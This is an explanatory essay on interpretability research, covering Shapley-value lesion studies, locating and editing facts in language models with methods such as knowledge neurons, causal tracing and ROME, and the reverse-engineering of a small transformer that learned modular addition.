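Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, explain how a network can carry information that it does not use. Their example is a recurrent network, where neurons feed back into one another. In their simplest case, the network holds one quantity in memory, κ, and two sets of weights connect κ to the activity *r* of its *N* neurons:

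$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \tanh(m_i\kappa)$$

The function tanh keeps each activity between −1 and 1. The weight *m* determines how much an observer can learn about κ by watching a neuron, while *n* determines how much the neuron contributes to κ. The two weights need not be correlated. The activity of a neuron with a large *m* and an *n* of zero tracks the memory perfectly but has no influence on it.

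To test this, Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember two bits, which gives four possible states, and then added 100 neurons that did not contribute to the memory. They also added strong random connections among all the neurons, so that a wiring diagram would not show which ones stored the memory. Disturbing the original neurons changed the stored state, but when the added neurons were disturbed, the network returned to its old state once the disturbance stopped. Dinc and colleagues call the added neurons redundant, but these neurons are not backups like those in GPT-2, because removing all of them at once would leave the memory intact.

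It is less clear how often training produces such neurons. The networks that the team trained on a three-bit version of the task had few if any. But those networks had one narrow job, and a language model has a great many, so information about one task could easily show up in neurons that serve another. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) argue that a unit's activity may not match its causal contribution because the rest of the network may amplify or discard its output.

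A negative result is hard to interpret. If a researcher can decode a fact from some neurons, but removing them changes nothing, the network may not use that information or may have another copy of it. Removing one part at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### Removing parts in many combinations

The obvious remedy is to remove parts together as well as singly. To turn the results into one number for each part, researchers use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort. Start with every part removed and put the parts back one by one in a random order. When part *i* goes back, note how much the network's score rises. The average rise over all possible orders is the part's Shapley value:

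$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

The *n* parts can be put back in *n*! orders *R*. *S* is the set of parts already in place when part *i* returns, and *v* is the network's score with only those parts working. The values of all the parts add up to the intact network's score minus its score with every part removed.

Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If either part is enough on its own, the first part added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. If the network needs both parts, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each part comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is ½ in both cases.

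| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A only, or with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between A and B | −1 | 1 |

Single removals give the parts too little total credit when they are duplicates and twice the correct total when they are partners. Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they are the same in both columns, so they can't show whether the parts are duplicates or partners. The interaction in the last row does show this. It is the joint contribution of the two parts minus what each contributes when the other is missing, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the duplicates and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the partners.

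Fakhar and Hilgetag applied both measures to a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced the network with an algorithm that imitates evolution, and it had only 19 neurons and 51 connections. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

First they removed one element at a time. Silencing either of two input neurons did the most harm, and silencing either of two other neurons improved the score. Silencing the output neuron for "no action" cut all 11 of its connections and did no harm, so the neuron seemed unimportant. Oddly, when they cut single connections, the worst damage came from cutting that neuron's connection to itself, which was one of the 11.

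Removing parts in combination resolved the puzzle. The "no action" neuron had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, nearly all of it due to its connection to itself. A connection to it from one of the inputs had a large negative value. That input tended to switch the neuron on, and the self-connection suppressed it. Cutting only the self-connection made the network choose "no action" too often, so the player froze. Cutting the input connection as well kept the neuron quiet, and the score recovered. Neuroscientists have seen the same pattern in cats, where a second injury can restore what a first one disrupted.

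Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value does not reveal a mechanism. They used the values to choose which two connections to examine, and worked out the rest by following the activity of four neurons during play.

The method quickly becomes expensive. With 19 neurons there are 524,288 combinations, and with 51 connections there are more than 2 quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders, which came to about 70,000 combinations with 16 games each, or more than a million games. For interactions between pairs of connections they could afford only 100 orders. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations, though 1,000 orders would need only about 144,000 tests of the model. Treating every weight of a 32-billion-weight model as a separate part would take 32 trillion tests. (Some methods for splitting up a model's weights search for the most damaging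 combinations instead of sampling at random.)

A more basic difficulty is that, on average, half of the other parts are missing when a part goes back in. Most of the networks used to calculate a Shapley value are therefore badly damaged, and the problem of what to replace a missing part with arises for all the missing parts at once. For example, cutting the input connection that had a negative value in the Space Invaders network made no particular difference to the intact player. The connection did harm only in networks that had already lost something else.

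## Can a single fact be located in a language model and removed or rewritten?

A researcher can choose one fact and look for the parts of a network that produce it, instead of measuring how much every part matters. For example, GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so something in its 1.5 billion weights must make that word likely. Since 2021, researchers have tried to find the weights responsible for such facts, and to delete the facts or overwrite them with false ones. Overwriting now works well on standard tests, but researchers disagree about whether it shows where the model stored the original fact.

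### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, worked with BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they used has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to *P*, the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_{0}^{1} P'(\alpha\bar{a})\,d\alpha$$

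Here $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P'$ is the rate at which *P* changes with that activation. The program raises the activation from zero to $\bar{a}$ in 20 steps and adds up the changes in *P*. The exact integral equals the drop in *P* when that one neuron is silenced, so the score can miss a neuron that has a duplicate.

A neuron could also score highly because it responds to grammar or to one particular word. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues worded each fact in about nine different ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most of them. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The team adjusted the filter for each kind of fact until the average fell between two and five, so the figure of four partly reflects that choice. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons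 on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. A 29% drop would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so the right answer may well still rank first. Some drop was also nearly guaranteed, because the team had picked neurons whose silencing lowers this probability. Their test on new sentences from the web is better evidence. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but much more weakly to a sentence that called Dublin the country's most iconic destination.

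Each feed-forward neuron has a vector of output weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The team then edited these vectors for the chosen neurons, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new answer's. After the edit, BERT gave the new answer for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when the team edited random neurons.

They also tried to erase whole categories of facts, such as people's birthplaces, by zeroing the output weights of 20 neurons. They measured the effect by perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 10 is like guessing among 10 words. Perplexity on birthplaces roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other facts rose by only 1.1%. But BERT was already very unsure of the birthplaces before the weights were zeroed.

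### Tracing the Space Needle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which tests whether restoring an activation is enough to recover an answer. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on the same prompt about the Space Needle, for which the correct answer was "Seattle". In the first run, they ran the model normally and saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model could no longer tell which landmark the prompt was about. In the third, they added the same noise but restored the saved activation at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

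Over 1,000 factual prompts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points. The largest recovery came around layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle" for the Space Needle). Feed-forward layers seemed to matter most there, since restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

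Meng and colleagues also restored an early activation while holding the later feed-forward layers at their noisy outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then did almost nothing, so their effect must pass through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding attention at its noisy outputs did not produce a similar pattern.

They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers receive a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it to the residual stream. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well.

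### Writing a new fact into one layer

Causal tracing changes activations, so it cannot show by itself that a layer's weights hold a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, like the four-weight example but far larger. Suppose they want the model to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris.

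They first need a key. They run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token. Next they need a value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing as little as possible how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, they write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

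The key is $k_*$, the new value is $v_*$, and $Wk_*$ is what the old matrix returned for that key. The bracket is therefore the correction that the output needs. The fraction determines which inputs receive it. For the key itself the fraction equals 1, so the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$. For another key *k*, the correction shrinks to

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

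If this second fraction is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower's key, the layer's output for the Eiffel Tower moves by 5% of the correction. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that reach the layer when the model processes Wikipedia text. Dividing by *C* shifts the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements to which the model had originally assigned a low probability. An edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested other wordings, and similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

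| GPT-2 XL | New answer beats old | Same, in other wordings | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one test they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model described Curie as working with "a fellow physician" and crediting him with the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. (Millikan did not work in astronomy either.)

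The formula produces an enormous change when it divides by a very small number. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe how a single edit can severely damage the whole model when the subject is one token long and comes first in the prompt. When they edited a model to place China in Antarctica, using the prompt "China is located on the continent of", its perplexity on ordinary text rose fifty-fold. A corrected version of the method avoids this problem.

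Meng and colleagues also tried editing at every layer. Edits carried over to other wordings best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly matched the tracing results, and they took the match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

But the formula works whether or not the layer held the old fact. The edit replaces $Wk_*$ without the researcher having to work out what it means, and the search for $v_*$ tries vectors until one produces the desired answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the layer supplied the old one.

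### Does editing work best where tracing points?

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing using averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly. For example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise cut this to 0.1%. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the feed-forward outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the layer and measured how much the false answer's probability rose.

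If editing works best where the model stores a fact, edits should be more successful at layers where tracing finds a stronger effect. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing a layer between 4 and 9 changed them.

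The test may have been too easy. On average, the edits raised the new answer's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried harder tasks. One was erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which seems well suited to localisation. Another was making the model give the right answer even when noise hid the subject, as it does in tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

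They suggest that an edit can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 normally supply "Seattle", a large enough push towards "Paris" at layer 6 may still determine the output. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to do so. This fits the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but successful edits would no longer support tracing.

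*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) extended the argument to a broader behaviour, answering questions truthfully. Earlier researchers had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model because a simple classifier could use those heads' activations to tell true answers from false ones. Shifting the heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that shifting the outputs of random heads in the same way had much less effect. Taken alone, these results looked like good evidence that truthfulness resides in the 16 heads.

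Then they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, using a training method that favours true answers over false ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as training across all the heads, but so did editing 16 random ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked equally well alone. None of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads had come from the crude edit, which suited the chosen heads better. If an edit works equally well in many places, its success in one of them is weak evidence of where the model stored anything. This applies to single facts, such as the Space Needle's location, as well as to truthfulness.

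Hase and colleagues themselves defend tracing as an answer to a different question, namely where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt. Tracing did point to the last token of the subject's name, which is also where edits work best on average. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that earlier methods located facts too coarsely. It reports that choosing individual neurons to edit changes the target fact more reliably, and disturbs similar facts less, than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. Better edits are a good reason to use the method, but Wang and Veitch's result suggests that they may not show where the fact is stored.

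*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that the link between tracing and editing depends on the model. It studied two models that start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing results were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Removing feed-forward layers gave much the same locations as tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method does not explain the difference. Because these correlations compare layers, even a perfect one would not show that tracing can pick the right layer for a particular fact.

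Tracing may point to different layers for the same fact depending on how the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 when the prompt began "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, the result moved between layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples from a software demonstration, and the layers do fall in one broad region. But a researcher who wants to edit exactly one layer has no obvious reason to prefer the layer found with one wording over the layer found with another.

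### A fact or a habit of words?

A successful edit may still have changed something narrower than a fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to English grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", both as sharply localised as any fact. Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It affected "scattered" too, which has no plural form but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode which words tend to occur together. Silencing them changed probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's grammatical choices.

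ROME does change answers, so Niu and colleagues objected to it on different grounds. Its edits did not reliably carry over when a fact was reversed or a word was replaced with a synonym. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Tests on larger sets of facts showed the same two weaknesses in GPT-2 XL and in a 7-billion-weight model. Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

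The toothache result is a fair criticism, because the model originally gave the same answer for "toothache" and "tooth pain", and anyone who believed the new claim would apply it to both. The edit misses "tooth pain" because ROME stores the new answer under a key derived from the word "toothache", and "tooth pain" produces a different key. The Canada result is less damaging. Meng and colleagues had already noted that GPT-2 XL seems to store "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. If the model's original knowledge runs in one direction, a one-way edit may be faithful to how the model stores facts, even though such knowledge would be odd in a person.

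Benz and colleagues found another sign that edited facts are not stored like the originals. They converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer of GPT-2 XL to see where an answer first appeared. For Elon Musk's birthplace, a word connected with South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. In this one example, the edit looks more like an override of the original fact than a replacement.

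### Cutting facts out with a mask

If a fact depends on weights scattered over many layers and neurons, searching for a single layer or a few neurons won't isolate it. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) allowed for this by using training to select individual weights, aiming to find a set whose removal would destroy a small group of facts and leave everything else alone.

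Each target was a group of related statements, such as 16 about kinds of communication. The program gave every weight in the upper half of the model a mask value of 1 (remove) or 0 (keep). Training needs values that can change gradually, so it adjusted a score between 0 and 1 for each weight and rounded the score whenever it ran the model. The weights themselves stayed fixed. The program searched for a mask that made this total small:

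$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term is small when the damaged model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary as it tries to complete the target statements. The second and third are small when its predictions match the original model's, on thousands of other facts in the same format and on ordinary Wikipedia text respectively. The last term grows as the program removes more weights. The λs set how much each term counts.

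In GPT-2 small, the program removed about 1.4% of the weights it could remove. The table gives the average results for seven groups of facts and for a variant in which the program had to remove whole neurons.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Change in perplexity on target facts (originally 162.4) | On other facts (73.2) | On ordinary text (37.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
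| As many random weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Chosen neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| As many random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing the chosen weights severely impaired recall of the target facts, even with 20 new wordings, and had little effect on anything else. The terms that protect other knowledge are essential. Without the one for other facts, perplexity on those facts rose by about 1,700, because the easiest way to remove 16 statements is to remove the ability to complete any statement of that kind. Whole neurons were too coarse a unit, since removing the chosen ones harmed other facts more than removing random ones did, as expected if each neuron serves several purposes.

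The damage also limited what the model could learn afterwards. Bayazit and colleagues removed weights that GPT-2 small needed for facts relevant to 363 common-sense questions, then trained it to answer such questions. Its accuracy on the 363 was 14.4 percentage points lower than the undamaged model's when they trained only the output layer, but only 3.6 points lower when they trained all the weights. (Whether removed facts are really gone is a separate question.)

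There seem to be many ways to break the recall of a fact, and the search finds one of them, so the "knowledge-critical" weights are not necessarily where the facts reside. When the team repeated the search for the same facts from a different random start, the two sets of weights overlapped by only 3–4%. (Overlap is the share of weights in either set that were in both, and two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.7%.) Removing only the weights common to three searches raised perplexity on the target facts by 7.9, whereas removing one complete set raised it by 379 on average. The sets are also large in absolute terms. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million removable weights, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000, for an average of 14 facts.

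### What facts learned early and late are good for

A fact is more useful if the model can combine it with others. Someone who learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo can work out that people in Doe's city speak Japanese. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how language models make this inference after fine-tuning only on where Doe lives.

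Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components work together. The informative components store the new association, from John Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components process the question and pass a representation of John Doe to the informative components. Downstream components then convert the result, Tokyo, into Japanese. They call the upstream and downstream components extractive structures, because these extract the stored fact and use it.

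Fine-tuning makes informative components easier to find, since the researcher has the weights from before and after. If $W_C$ and $W'_C$ are the old and new weights of part *C*, and *R* measures how well the model answers, the part's score is

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

In words, give the original model the new weights for one part only and see how much its answer improves. For a downstream part, they keep its old weights but feed it what it would receive in the fine-tuned model. An upstream part should matter more once the later layers have their new weights. (To save time, they estimated all three scores with calculus instead of running every swap.)

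In OLMo-7b, a model with 7 billion weights, the scores depended on where the new fact came in the chain of reasoning. When the question started from the new fact, as with John Doe's city, the important weight changes were in early and middle layers. When the model needed the new fact second, they were in the late layers. For example, to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, the model must first work out that the temple is in Tokyo and then use the new fact "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe".

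Feng and colleagues confirmed this by freezing some layers before fine-tuning. The table shows the average number of wrong options the model ranked above the right answer, so 0 is perfect.

| Layers free to change | New fact needed first: the fact itself | Its implication | New fact needed second: the fact itself | Its implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
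| Last 8 only | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model could learn the facts perfectly in either group of layers, but the conclusions it could draw from them depended on the group. This is because a prompt passes through the layers once, in order. If the link from John Doe to Tokyo is stored in the last few layers, Tokyo appears too late for the model to look up the language spoken there. If the name of Tokyo's mayor is stored in the early layers, the prompt has already passed through them by the time the model works out that the question is about Tokyo.

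This is the best answer so far to Hase and colleagues, who found that an edit's location hardly affected whether it changed the answer, carried over to other wordings and spared similar subjects. Location does matter for what the model can infer from the new fact. Feng and colleagues conclude that an edit should change a fact throughout the model, which is very different from finding the one layer that holds it. Even then, some inferences fail. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often don't learn that B is A, so the failed edit to Canada's capital may not reflect a problem specific to editing.

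They also asked how a model acquires extractive structures. They hypothesised that it learns them when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then use the stored fact instead of memorising the consequence. To test this, they invented a rule that paired 20 cities with 20 animals, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo", for example, implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both statements for 80 names, and then on only the "dax" statements for 20 new names. Models that had seen the facts before the consequences, or the two mixed together, could usually infer the new "wug" statements. Models that had seen all the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same 80 examples.

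In a second test, the team took the weight update from training on the consequences and added it to a model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average number of wrong animals ranked above the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13, which suggests that the update held more than memorised answers. With an update from a model that had trained on the consequences without the facts, the average was 8.38. Feng and colleagues found both effects in Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b as well as in OLMo-7b, though the result often depended on how fast they trained the model.

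### The researcher has to name the fact

These experiments start from a fact that someone has already written down. The knowledge-neuron score needs the right answer in order to measure its probability, and causal tracing needs a prompt and the answer to restore. ROME requires a subject and a new answer. Bayazit and colleagues had to list the statements to suppress, and Feng and colleagues taught the model the facts they later located. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) observes that research on editing concentrates on facts because a fact has a clear unit to change and a clear target output.

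Testing a long list of facts could partly substitute for discovering what a model has learned. Dai and colleagues needed about 13 seconds to find the neurons for one fact, so searching for all 27,738 facts in their collection would take a little over four days. But the search would miss anything the model had learned that nobody thought to put on the list, however many neurons it involved.

Benz and colleagues built software that offers one way to look without a fact in mind. It converts each feed-forward neuron's output weights into scores for every word in the vocabulary and lets the user search the results. A researcher could find a neuron that favours "Seattle" this way. The list of favoured words would not show whether the neuron responds to the Space Needle, the word "downtown" or something else, so the researcher would have to guess and test the guess.

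## Has everything a network learned ever been read from its weights?

The best candidate is a small transformer that learned a single rule, addition modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it and reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that they had fully reverse-engineered its algorithm. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons, and roughly 227,000 weights, far more than the two-neuron election network. A follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), called the algorithm "completely understandable". Researchers have since found parts that the first account left unexplained, and they disagree about whether that account describes the right algorithm.

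### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon answered the training sums perfectly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. Here it suggests that the network had learned a rule, since it could not have memorised sums it was never trained on.

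According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 takes *k* full turns around a circle. The first weight matrix supplies the cosine and sine of this angle. Later layers combine the two inputs by using these identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
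$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last matrices then give each possible answer *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero.

For example, 3 + 10 = 1 on an ordinary clock. With a frequency of 1, each hour is 30°, so 3 has an angle of 90° (cosine 0, sine 1) and 10 has an angle of 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87). The first identity gives 0 × 0.5 − 1 × (−0.87) = 0.87, and the second gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.87) = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle of the number 1. So the answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

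With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one only 1.4.

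### Removing the frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the first weight matrix, which has a list of 113 weights for each dimension of the residual stream. Only six of the 56 frequencies were strong. Later layers made significant use of five of those six, which the team called the key frequencies.

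They then tested the reading by removing frequencies. When they rewrote the network's final scores as waves and deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.

They made a second cut just after the feed-forward neurons. The weights that turn these neurons' activations into scores respond almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them made the network worse than one that gives all 113 answers the same probability. This cut changed activations, but deleting the same directions from the weight matrix directly after it would have had the same effect.

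| What remained | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.00000024 |
| Only the key frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten key directions after the neurons | 0.00000012 |
| Everything except the ten key directions | 5.27 |
| (Equal probability for all answers) | 4.73 |

The same kind of test also showed that the network was forming the rule long before this showed in its answers to new sums. During the first 1,400 passes, removing the key frequencies did little harm to its performance on the training sums, so it was relying on memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 passes the harm grew steadily, although accuracy on new sums had not yet improved.

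These results are much stronger evidence than the damage from silencing arbitrary groups of neurons, because the hypothesis predicted which cuts would matter. But they confirm only that the network uses these five frequencies, not how it adds with them, since any method of addition that used the same five could pass the same tests.

The reading is also incomplete. A formula that adds up the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores and assigns the right answers even higher probability than the network does. The other 5% of the variation may be useless for addition, but the weights still produce it. The team could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well as simple combinations of waves at one frequency, but not the other 79.

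### Clock or pizza?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some similar networks seemed to use a different method. The paper called the method described above the "clock". The clock must multiply the cosine for one number by the cosine for the other, and attention can help because it multiplies one quantity by another. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. Attention in those networks could then only add the two vectors.

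In the pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 6 + 7 on a clock, the midpoint lies at 195°, halfway between 180° and 210°. Doubling this gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of the answer, 1. For 3 + 10, the midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling gives 30° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle gives the same result for both halves of the line. The name comes from the slices around these lines.

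The weakness is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart, which lowers the score for the right answer.

| Sum on a clock | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Right answer's clock score | Right answer's pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 195° | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 195° | 30° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 + 10 = 1 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 + 10 = 2 | none (at the centre) | none | 1 | 0 |

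The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 3 and 9, so the method cannot distinguish the two sums. Using several frequencies reduces the problem, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a fixed-attention network, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

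They had good evidence that this network did not use the clock method. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for only 75%. When they varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other, though some in between appeared to mix the two.

Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the team's standard. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The standard was strict, so some of the rest may have used imperfect circles, but others placed the numbers along a line or a twisting three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

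### Inside the feed-forward layer

Neither account explained how the feed-forward neurons double the angle. Nanda and colleagues had described the layer's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues had tried every input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle. Yet each neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, a step called ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention and worked out how such neurons could double an angle.

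They found that each neuron has a main frequency and a shift, φ, which sets the angle at which it responds most strongly. Its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency as its input weights, but with a shift of almost exactly 2φ. This pattern matches a formula from calculus:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

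The left side is the total that infinitely many neurons, one for every possible shift, would add to the score of answer *c*. The right side is the score the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons for each frequency, so it approximates the integral, as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the approximation was off by only 3–5%.

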